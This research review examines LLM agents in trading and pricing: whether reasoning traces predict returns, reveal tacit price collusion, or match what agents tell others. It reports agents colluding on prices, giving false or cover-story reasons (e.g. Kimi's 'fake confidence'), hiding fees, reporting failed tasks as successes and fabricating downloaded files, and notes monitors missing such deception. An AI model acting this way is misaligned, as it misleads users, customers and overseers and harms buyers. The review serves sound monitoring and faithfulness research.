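An investor might choose between agents by how well they argue for their trades. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, tested whether this would be profitable. Their agents took roles such as valuation or risk specialist, then proposed, criticised and revised stock portfolios using historical data from 2021 to 2025. GPT-5 rated the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on its logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims.

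Across 210 runs, the average rating was almost uncorrelated with the portfolio's return over the next quarter (*r* = 0.03) and with its Sharpe ratio (*r* = 0.07), a measure of return relative to risk. However, nearly all the ratings were close to 0.84, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect and provides little evidence about agents that reason badly.

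Prompts with detailed instructions about evidence and causal reasoning raised the average rating from 0.72 to 0.84. But in 35 market scenarios, three agents with these prompts earned an average of 4.08% per quarter, compared with 4.16% for three agents with basic prompts. The detailed prompts also made the portfolios less volatile, partly because the agents kept 17% of their money in cash instead of 8%.

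Huang and colleagues suggest that the ratings measure how coherent an argument is, and that a coherent argument based on public information may still predict prices poorly. Returns cannot show whether a trace is faithful either, because a trade can make or lose money whether or not the trace gives the agent's real reasons for it.

Another possible reason is that the portfolios did not always follow from the arguments. In one setup that combined Anthropic and OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found coherent reasoning but inconsistent allocations in 10 of 17 runs. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for portfolio agents, uses a judge model to rate how well the chosen weights follow from the agent's analysis. In tests on a year of past data, the average rating was 2.12 out of 5. Some agents gave every stock the same weight after an analysis that stressed the differences between them, and others bought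 stocks that their analysis had not recommended. The agents were not responsible for every mismatch, since the software around them also affected the final portfolio.

Wang's poker agents rarely had this problem, but they only had to repeat a word such as "call". A portfolio agent has to turn pages of analysis into a list of percentages. A trace may therefore explain why an agent chose a stock without explaining why it put 12% of its money there rather than 4%.

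### One stock at a time

Good reasons for each holding may not justify the portfolio as a whole. Xue (2026) examined this problem in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* using TradeArena, a test system that records an agent's reasoning, its intended portfolio and any changes a separate risk program makes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about 51 American stocks.

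Two of these stocks, GOOGL and GOOG, are different classes of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their returns had a correlation of 0.994, so owning both offers almost no protection against a fall in either. GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave the pair a combined target weight of 1.6, where 1 is the value of the whole portfolio. The risk program cut this to about 0.1 or less. GPT-5.5 did the same with the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron, and Gemini made similar choices with smaller weights.

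The agents mostly justified these holdings one stock at a time, for example by pointing to a recent rise in its price. They rarely mentioned diversification or noted that two stocks moved together. Xue calls this a correlation blind spot. The execution log shows the concentrated portfolio, and the rationales suggest that the agent may have built it by judging each stock separately, without ever considering the combined risk.

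The size of the cuts does not establish this, because the risk program limited every stock to 8% of the portfolio and would have cut such large positions even if the two stocks had been unrelated. It also made 2,040 cuts to a strategy of buying and holding all the stocks, more than the 1,200 it made to Gemini's decisions. The rationales do not establish it either, since an agent might notice the correlation, want a concentrated bet and not write that down.

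To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could rerun the agent with GOOG replaced by an unrelated company whose price had recently risen by the same amount, and compare the weights. If the agent asked for as much of the new pair, the correlation had probably not affected its original decision, and omitting it from the rationale would have been correct.

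## Do the traces of pricing agents reveal collusion?

Companies that sell similar products can keep their prices high without agreeing to do so. Each one sees what the others charge and expects them to match any price cut, so none cuts its prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, companies make an agreement, for example in a meeting or by email. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) explains that the major economies punish explicit collusion but largely permit tacit collusion, partly because people find collusion very hard to sustain without communicating.

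Tacit collusion seems to be easier for pricing agents. They also write down reasons for their prices, so a supervisor might hope to catch collusion by reading those reasons.

### The competitive price and the joint-profit price

Most experiments on this question use the same simple market. In its basic version, two firms each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices at the same time in every round. Most buyers prefer the cheaper product, but some stay with the dearer one and some buy nothing. If both firms charge *p*, each sells to a share *q* of the buyers:

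*q* = *x* ÷ (2*x* + 1), where *x* = exp(4(2 − *p*))

The 1 after the plus sign represents the outside option, which is to buy from neither firm. Each firm's profit is (*p* − 1)*q*.

At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

| Price at both firms | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per firm |
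|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 6% | 0.223 |
| 1.70 | 13% | 0.304 |
| 1.92 (joint-profit) | 27% | 0.337 |

At a price of 1.92, each firm is tempted to cut. If one firm cuts to 1.60 and the other stays at 1.92, the first firm's profit rises to 0.405 and the other's falls to 0.173. But if the other firm then matches the cut, both earn only 0.272. A firm that expects its rival to match does better by staying at 1.92.

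Researchers usually measure collusion by comparing the average profit, π, with the profits at the competitive price (π*ₙ*) and the joint-profit price (π*ₘ*):

Δ = (π − π*ₙ*) ÷ (π*ₘ* − π*ₙ*)

If both firms charge 1.70, Δ is (0.304 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. Some studies use prices instead of profits, which gives about 0.50 for the same case. A weakness of the profit version is that it falls when prices are high enough to drive buyers away. If both firms charged 3.00, Δ would be about −1.6, even though buyers would be paying twice the competitive price.

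### Replacing an agent's plan

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began the research on collusion between language-model agents in this market with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, did not know the demand formula, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Like Ouyang and Sui's traders, they wrote plans and insights each round and read them in the next.

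Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version added that the agent should not do anything to "undermine profitability". The other included the fact that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum. When asked, agents with the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so the second version drew agents' attention to something they already knew.

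The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% of the sentences about avoiding a price war came from agents with the first version.

To test whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs. They replaced an agent's plan with one sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038.

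Erasing the insights may also have affected prices, but both experiments did this, so it cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The content of the plans evidently mattered. The effect was small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. The experiments also measured only the next price, in rounds 2 to 13, so they do not show whether such a plan would keep pushing prices up.

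The sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 for agents with the second version of the instructions but by only 0.020 for agents with the first. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the first version were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though they seldom wrote about them. If so, this motive was much more common than mentions of it in the plans.

Asking a model about collusion is no more reliable. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and received an assurance that it would not.

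### Searching for suspicious words

A supervisor with thousands of plans to check might search them for words such as "collude". *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) has the data to judge how well this would work. The study used the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning switched off or minimized. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, and every agent wrote a short plan and a short lesson each round. In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05.

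| Model | Notes that mention collusion | Notes that mention cooperation or coordination | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 24.0% | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 23.2% | 53.2% | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Claude | 20.8% | 46.4% | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.62 | −0.15 |

(The prices and Δ come from markets in which all four firms used the same model. The word counts also include mixed markets.)

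Searching the traces for "collude" would flag DeepSeek most often, even though its prices were the closest to competitive. In half of its runs, the firms undercut each other until prices were near the competitive level, but the agents still described the result as tacit collusion.

The same search would find no collusion in GPT's plans, although its buyers paid the most. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted well above the level that would maximize the firms' joint profit. The plans contained only a rule for staying close to the other firms' prices, with no calculation of profit. The firms lost money by this, so it was not successful collusion, but buyers would have paid less under a cartel.

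Agents can also be wrong about how well they are doing. In four runs, all the Gemini firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which earned them less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the firms described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The content of agents' traces also depends on what information the agents have. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information available to pricing agents. When agents saw a full history that included the rival's prices, 96 to 99% of their traces discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When agents saw only summaries without the rival's prices, 3 to 6% of their traces did. These agents also set much lower prices. A link between writing about rivals and charging high prices may therefore arise because both depend on the same information.

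Even a more capable reader may not be able to detect collusion from the traces. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* reports an experiment that steered the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 agents towards either very collusive or very competitive pricing. Another language model analysed the traces and could not tell the two kinds apart by their meaning.

### Comparing reasons with prices

A more thorough check compares what an agent claims to respond to with what its prices actually respond to. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, did this for nine models. In each run, two or three copies of one model set prices for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent saw the previous round's prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step, and chose a price.

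For markets with two firms, Lee and Park drew two graphs of causes and effects. For the first, another language model listed every claim in the reasoning that one thing affects another, such as "a lower price will increase my sales". The graph included claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. Lee and Park built the second graph from the record of prices, sales and profits. It linked one variable to another if the first variable's past values helped to predict the second, or if another statistical method found a connection.

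The main comparison uses four variables: the agent's price, its rival's price, the agent's sales and its profit. Overlap, *J*, is the number of pairs linked in both graphs divided by the number linked in at least one. Directional agreement, φ, is the share of the common pairs in which the arrow points the same way. The paper's combined score simplifies to:

*C* = (3*J* + 2φ + 1) ÷ 6

It ranges from about 0.17 to 1. (The paper describes a further rescaling to start at zero, but most of its published scores match this formula without it.)

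Suppose an agent writes that its price affects its sales, that its sales affect its profit, and that its rival's price affects its own price. In the data, the first two links hold but the third does not, and the rival's price affects the agent's sales instead. Two of the four linked pairs appear in both graphs, so *J* is 0.5. The arrows for those two pairs point the same way in both graphs, so φ is 1 and *C* is 0.75.

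Lee and Park measured intent separately. They used a list of words to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified a price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was higher, and neutral if it was similar. They then calculated how far the shares of the three categories in the reasoning differed from those in the prices. This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the reasoning and the prices have no category in common.

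The two-firm collusion scores need a correction first. The paper's appendix gives profits of 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the joint-profit price, but the demand model gives 0.223 and 0.337. The appendix apparently leaves out the parameter for how strongly buyers react to prices. On the published scale, competitive pricing therefore scores about 0.30 instead of 0, and the highest possible score is 1.16, which is also the highest score the paper records for any round. The table shows the published and corrected scores for the five highest-scoring models.

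| Model | Δ, two firms (published) | Δ, two firms (corrected) | Δ, three firms | Combined score *C* | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.937 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.861 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.856 | 0.333 |

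(*C* and intent divergence are for two firms.)

Sonnet colluded the most and had the second-lowest combined score of the nine models. GPT-5 had the highest combined score but still earned more than the competitive profit. It earned roughly what two firms would make if both charged 1.56. Across all nine models, collusion was not clearly related to the combined score, although nine models are too few to rule out a relationship.

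*AI Agent Observability in Finance* concludes from this study that reading the reasoning alone cannot detect collusion, but the results for the Claude models suggest otherwise. These models expressed cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the models' reasoning. However, a check for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour would not flag an agent that openly describes its cooperation.

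### Testing the measures

An agent can get a high combined score without explaining its prices accurately. Four variables form only six pairs, and most of the possible links describe the market rather than the agent's decision. In any market of this kind, a firm's price affects its sales and its sales affect its profit. Only the links that lead to the agent's own price describe how it chose that price. The agent in the example above claimed one such link and was wrong about it, but still scored 0.75.

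The comparison also omits the claims most relevant to collusion. The language model that read the reasoning looked for eight variables, including the agent's long-term strategy and the risk of a price war, but Lee and Park left these two out of the comparison because they have no counterpart in the data. GPT-5's high score therefore doesn't cover anything it wrote about strategy.

The results also depend on the threshold for including a claim. When a claim had to appear in 30% of the rounds, GPT-5's overlap fell from 0.917 to 0.587 and Haiku's from 0.883 to 0.411. At a 20% threshold, Qwen-2.5 14B had a slightly higher combined score than GPT-5.

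For three firms, the method is simpler and weaker. It draws a link from one firm to another in the reasoning graph if the first firm's agent refers to the second in at least 5 of 300 rounds. Almost any agent could reach that threshold, because the prompt lists both competitors' prices and asks the agent to consider their behaviour. If the reasoning graph contains all six possible links, its overlap with the price graph depends only on how many links the price graph contains.

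The published three-firm scores also don't follow from the paper's formula. In one GPT-5 run, all six links matched, which should give an overlap of 1, but the paper reports 0.682. For a Sonnet run with one match out of six, it reports 0.263 instead of 0.17.

A more basic problem with looking for links in prices is that successful collusion can hide them. In one three-firm run, the Sonnet agents reached a price near the joint-profit level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A statistical test can detect very little when prices hardly move. GPT-5's firms went through a price war and a recovery, which gave the test much more price movement to analyze. Sonnet's low scores may therefore reflect steady prices rather than inaccurate reasoning. An agent might sincerely write that it will match any price cut, but if its rival never cuts, the data will show no sign of this.

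The intent measure has a similar flaw because it compares prices with each other rather than with the competitive price. Two firms that both charge 1.92 every round count as neutral, while a firm that charges 1.90 against a rival's 1.92 may count as competitive.

Two further experiments would make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could compare the reasoning from one run with the prices from another run of the same model. If the scores stayed about as high, they would mostly be measuring the market. Researchers could also insert a price cut by the rival and see whether the agent responds as it said it would in its reasoning. Lee and Park suggest testing agents this way on hypothetical competitor actions, but warn that an agent might recognise the test and adapt its reasoning.

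### Accurate reasoning and high prices

These flaws do not affect the paper's central point, because even a perfect measure of faithfulness could miss collusion. Suppose two pricing agents each write, "At 1.80 I earned 0.33. When I cut to 1.60, the other firm followed and I earned 0.27. I will stay at 1.80." Both statements about profit are correct for the two-firm market. If interventions also confirm that this reasoning determines the price, the trace accurately and completely explains the agent's decision. It contains no intention to collude, but buyers still pay 1.80 instead of 1.47.

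The harm comes from the two agents' decisions together. Either agent's policy would do much less harm against a rival that kept undercutting it, yet the agent's own trace could be the same.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show how much the outcome depends on the other firms. They tested DeepSeek-R1 agents instructed to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

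| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When two patient agents competed, their reasoning emphasized avoiding destructive price wars. The patient agents had the same kind of goal in each case, but their effect on buyers ranged from negligible to severe. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at outcomes, because high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them.

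Collusion is easier to identify in an experiment than in a real market. Researchers who design the market can calculate the competitive price, but a regulator rarely knows the demand for a product well enough to do the same, and a high price may reflect high costs or strong demand. Traces could help investigators decide what to test. If an agent writes that it rejected a profitable price cut because its rival would retaliate, an investigator can rerun the decision with a rival that never retaliates and see whether the agent cuts its price. The result would show whether the expected retaliation was keeping the price high, even if neither agent used the word "collusion".

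### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways to lower prices. The study repeated Fish and colleagues' two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using both versions of the original instructions. Only the version that stressed profitability led to average prices above the competitive level, so the results below are for that version, with seven runs per row. The collusion score is based on prices.

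| Measure | Average price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that a regulator is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Penalty for sustained high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices near 1.47 | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The warning helped, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Evidence from other models is mixed. The DeepSeek-R1 agents in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* kept colluding when their prompts told them not to, while Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction.

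The penalty reduced each firm's profit by an estimated chance of detection multiplied by the damages the firm had built up through overcharging. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the formula. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also lowered the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39, and they charged less than that.

Garra also counted the sentences about price wars in the agents' plans under both versions of the instructions, and found 1,610 without any measure, 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the third seller. Garra concludes that all three measures reduced such language, but the first count appears to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each. That works out to about 38 sentences per run without any measure, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the third seller.

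If those counts are right, agents wrote about price wars more often under the penalty, even though it brought their prices close to the competitive level. A supervisor who treated such sentences as a warning sign would have become more worried as prices became more competitive. The agents' plans also gave no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. They could see that high prices had become less profitable, but not that a regulator was the reason.

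## Can others rely on the reasons an agent gives them?

Researchers who study pricing agents can read the agents' private notes, but a finance director, a customer or another company's agent usually sees only the stated rationale. If an agent leaves something out of its private reasoning without intending to hide it, it will probably leave it out of the rationale too. But an agent can also write down one reason in private and give its reader another, in which case even faithful private reasoning does not help the reader.

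GPT-4 did this in the insider-trading experiment mentioned above, run in 2023 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. After trading on a tip about a coming merger, it usually gave its manager an innocent explanation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiment put strong pressure on it to commit one particular offence. Later studies have looked for the same gap in more ordinary work.

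### A secret and a direct question

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, studied agents that have a legitimate reason to hide the truth. Four employees of a fictional company have their personal agents divide two tasks among them over Slack. Each task needs one data scientist, either Alice or Carol. The first also needs Bob, an engineer, and the second needs Dan, a product manager. Alice and Carol have each told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment. Each has also written privately that she is badly underprepared for the task with Dan. Their agents can read these messages.

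The agents have instructions not to reveal anything their employees shared privately, but Dan's agent asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle". Once Alice's agent decides to keep her away from Bob, it can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in.

Ten runs with each of seven open models produced 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob.

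| What the agent told the others | Agents |
|---|---|
| At least one false claim | 41 |
| No false claim, but a true consideration presented as the real reason | 66 |
| Neither | 28 |

Most of the 28 declined to explain. 41 agents, including some in each of the three groups, also revealed the real reason. Usually neither Alice's agent nor Carol's gave in, so only 16 of the 70 runs ended with someone on each task.

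In some runs, the agent's private reasoning contradicts the message it posts. An agent based on Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning that Alice felt unprepared for the task with Dan (T2) and added, "Deploying fake confidence in T2 is fine." It then posted in her name that this task was "where I'm useful from day one".

Few agents were this frank. Twenty of the 41 agents acknowledged in their reasoning, before making their false claim, that it was false or that they could not verify it. But in 18 of these cases the agent then argued the doubt away, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true. One agent reasoned that calling Carol a strong candidate would contradict her own assessment, played the contradiction down, and concluded that the claim was "not a lie". The other 21 agents had read the fact that contradicted their claim but never connected the two in their reasoning. Taraz and colleagues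 point out that a monitor looking for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of these cases. A monitor that compared each message with the documents the agent had read would have a better chance of catching them.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models give more honest recommendations when they reason first, and that honesty increases with the length of the reasoning. However, the traces did not reliably indicate the final recommendation, so a reader could not use them to predict whether a given recommendation would be honest.

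Telling agents not to lie did little to reduce false claims in the Slack experiment. Taraz and colleagues instructed 100 agents based on five of the models never to lie on their employee's behalf, and 28 still made false claims, compared with 30 of 100 without the instruction. The number that made false claims without ever acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. This small difference may be chance, but if it is real, the instruction made the private reasoning less informative.

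Instructions about confidentiality had a much larger effect. With no such instruction, 71% of agents revealed that the problem was Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a stricter one. The share of agents that avoided deception also fell, from 38% to about 20%. A company that tells its agents to keep secrets should therefore expect some cover stories, unless it also tells them that they may decline to answer.

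### Testing an excuse

A variation of the experiment tests whether the reason an agent gives is the one that matters. George, a colleague, asks Alice for a meeting at 4 pm, and Bob then proposes the same time for the first meeting about his task. Alice's agent can accept George's request and present it as a commitment that rules out working with Bob.

Agents based on seven models presented this clash as a fixed obstacle in 28 of 70 runs. The researchers then removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob but kept both requests for 4 pm. Alice took Bob's task in all 62 runs of this version, and in 58 her agent asked George to move the meeting or declined his time. The clash was real in both versions, so checking Alice's calendar would have confirmed the excuse. But the agents gave the clash as a reason for refusing Bob's task only when they already had another reason to refuse.

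Other agents in these negotiations often doubted what they were told. Taraz and colleagues had a language model search the full records of 82 runs under the strict confidentiality instruction. In 60 of them, it found at least one agent that suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful, with 187 such cases overall. One common trigger was an obstacle that the group could easily work around. In one run, Carol's agent reasoned that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem, then listed the hours when Alice was free and asked her to switch tasks.

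The model that found these doubts did not check whether they were correct, so the count does not show that agents are good at detecting false reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents each knew that their own employee was avoiding Bob, and in 62 runs at least one of them considered that the other might be doing the same. An agent from another company would rarely have such a good clue.

The researchers designed the scenario to block most honest options, for example by telling the agents not to hand the decision to someone else. The rates it produced are therefore weak evidence of how often agents mislead people in ordinary work.

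### Disclosures to customers, users and subordinates

Agents also give misleading reports in business tasks where they have no secret to protect. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models jobs such as advising investors and setting delivery charges. Of the 828 cases in their benchmark, EconSafeBench, 38% test whether the agent discloses information honestly. When the models acted in these cases, they broke the disclosure rules between 7.0% (GLM-5) and 28.1% (o3-mini) of the time.

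Agents can deceive people without being asked to. When designing offers for customers with only a performance target, agents hid fees in 29 to 91% of offers, depending on the model. When giving investment advice under the same condition, they gave false information in 31 to 71% of cases, for example by matching a competitor's higher return instead of giving the product's own. When the user explicitly requested a falsehood, the rate was at most 12%. The models seem to recognise a request to lie more reliably than a situation in which lying would help them reach a target.

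EconSafeBench scores the agents' commands and reports, not their private reasoning, so it cannot show whether an agent knew that a statement was misleading. The rates also leave out cases where the agent did nothing. When given only a target, GLM-5 did nothing in 77% of the hidden-fee cases, so its rate of 36% is based on few offers.

An agent's reports to its own user may not be much more reliable than what it tells customers. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked agents based on 11 models about the contents of a file but disabled the tools for reading it. GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. In other tasks, some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the document the user had asked them to download. The study counts a report as deceptive if it makes a failed task look successful, whether or not the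 agent meant to mislead. It also found that requiring a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, made unreported failures much more common.

Agents that supervise other agents may understate what they are doing. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which a manager agent wrote reviews of two traders and divided capital between them. When the firm's founder began to attach consequences to performance, the average difference between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. Yet only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away. The researchers searched for a fixed list of phrases, so they may have missed threats that were worded differently, but a trader who waited for such a warning would usually have lost capital without receiving one.

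### Cheap talk

In economics, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing and that the listener cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a simple version of that model.

A sender knows a random number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. A receiver reads the message and chooses an action *a*. Their payoffs are

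receiver: −(*a* − ω)²

sender: −(*a* − ω − *b*)²

The receiver wants *a* to equal ω, and the sender wants it to be higher by an amount *b*, the sender's bias.

Suppose ω measures how safe a trade is, and a trader agent wants the risk manager to rate the trade 0.12 higher than it deserves. If the manager believed the trader's number, the trader would add 0.12 every time. A manager who knew this would subtract 0.12, which would give the trader a reason to add more, so exact numbers cannot stay credible.

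A vaguer message can be believed. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender reveals at most which of several intervals contains ω. In this version, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.12, there can be two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the manager responds to each with its midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. A trader with ω = 0.26 would like a rating of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it does not care which message it sends. A trader with ω = 0.20 would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it tells the truth because the only available lie would raise its rating too much.

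The largest possible number of intervals is

*N* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives seven intervals for a bias of 0.01 and two for 0.12. At 0.25 or more there is only one, and the message carries no information.

The eight models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed far more than this. The researchers scored the messages from 0 (no information about ω) to 1 (complete information). With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.183, but the models averaged 0.815, excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format. The models mostly stated the true number, ω, plus their bias, *b*. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of ω + *b*.

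How much this helps the receiver depends on whether they know the sender's bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, while one who takes the number at face value chooses exactly the action the sender wanted. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls the second response credulity, meaning more trust than the sender's incentives justify.

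The models could also have been less open. When the researchers told the reasoning models how many intervals the theory allows, the models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages. Telling models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The information in their messages therefore came from a habit of stating numbers, which a different prompt or different training could change.

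### Typed claims and random audits

An exchange is no longer purely cheap talk if the receiver can check some of the sender's statements. Bańka and Chudziak included such checks in their experiment with a trader and a risk manager, both based on GPT-4.1. They call the intended result an explanatory equilibrium, in which agents keep exchanging useful reasons because the receiver checks enough of them.

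The trader proposes a trade, which may be a hedge that reduces an existing risk or a speculation. The trade must stay within limits on risk and on net delta, a measure of how strongly the position responds to price changes. The trader sends four typed claims with the proposal, in a fixed format that a program can check. They state the intention behind the trade, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its net delta is within the limit, and how confident the trader is. The trader also adds a short text, which averaged 17 to 18 words.

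The manager audits each proposal with probability *q*. An audit checks some or all of the four claims against the truth, and the manager rejects the trade if any checked claim is false and accepts it otherwise. Without an audit, the manager decides from the typed claims and ignores the free text. The manager rejects borderline proposals that come without claims, but trades comfortably within the limits can pass without them.

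Bańka and Chudziak compared traders that sent claims with traders that sent only the proposed trade, running 1,000 episodes per setting. About half of all proposals were borderline, meaning genuine hedges that complied with the limits but came within 8% of them. Joint welfare is the sum of the two agents' payoffs after subtracting the costs of writing and auditing.

| Probability of an audit | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims | Gain |
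|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

(These figures are for borderline proposals.)

With claims, the manager approved over 96% of borderline proposals at every level of auditing. Without them, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always did. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the possibility of checking claims, more than the extra text, lets the agents cooperate.

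The table does not support that conclusion very well. Most of the gain, 1.40 of at most 1.61, appears when there are no audits. More auditing lowers welfare with claims from 1.64 to 1.54, but the gain still rises because welfare without claims falls further.

Traders who gave no claims did badly because the manager's rule required it to reject their borderline proposals. Every borderline proposal complied with the limits, so these rejections were all mistakes, and a manager that approved every borderline trade without reading anything would have done at least as well as one that read the claims. The comparison therefore shows the harm done by strictly rejecting proposals that lack claims, but it cannot show whether the claims helped the manager tell good trades from bad ones.

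### How likely must detection be?

Audits are supposed to stop the trader from lying about trades that break the limits. Suppose the trader has such a trade. If it misreports and gets approval, it gains *V*. If the manager detects the lie, the trader loses *L*. Let *p* be the probability of detection, and let *C*ₘ and *C*ₕ be the costs of writing the misleading and the honest report. The expected payoff from lying is

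(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*ₘ

An honest report leads to rejection, so its payoff is just −*C*ₕ. Lying does not pay if

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*ₘ ≤ −*C*ₕ

which rearranges to

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ

(The published condition has the two writing costs the other way round, but its own payoff formulas give this version.) If both reports cost the same to write, the condition is simply

*p* ≥ *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

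A lie is caught only if the manager audits the proposal and the audit detects the lie, so *p* cannot be higher than *q*. Bańka and Chudziak tested three combinations of reward and penalty with *q* = 0.3. For each combination, the table shows the detection probability it requires and what a lie would earn on average if every audit caught it, ignoring writing costs.

| Setting | *V* | *L* | Detection needed | Average payoff from lying | Bad approvals |
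|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| Harsh penalty | 1 | 4 | 1/5 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

Bad approvals are the share of accepted proposals that broke the limits. In the first two settings, a 30% audit rate could not make lying unprofitable, however accurate the audits were. A trader that cared only about its payoff would have lied whenever it had a forbidden trade, and the manager would have approved the roughly 70% of those trades that it did not audit. Only the harsh penalty could have deterred such a trader, and only if audits caught at least two-thirds of the lies they examined. Yet bad approvals were close to zero in all three settings.

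### What kept bad approvals low?

The trader probably lied only rarely. In the main experiment, with the baseline payoffs, bad approvals stayed below 1% even when the manager never audited. Without audits, a lie could not lead to a penalty and would have earned the trader the full reward.

The audit results fit this explanation. About 20% of audits failed in the baseline and high-temptation settings, but an audit also fails if the trader truthfully reports that a trade exceeds a limit. Many failures were probably of this kind, and the manager could have rejected those trades from the claims alone. If the failures had instead been lies that could win approval, about 20% of the unaudited proposals would have contained such lies too, since the manager chose at random which ones to audit. Bad approvals would then have been around 15%, rather than the 0.2 to 0.4% in the table.

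Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rates to deterrence, and report that checking one randomly chosen claim worked about as well as checking all four. Bad approvals were 0.6% with one claim and 1.0% with four. But when the manager checked only one claim, no audit failed, so the trader was never penalized and the audits never stopped a trade. The trader's honesty would explain this result at least as well as deterrence.

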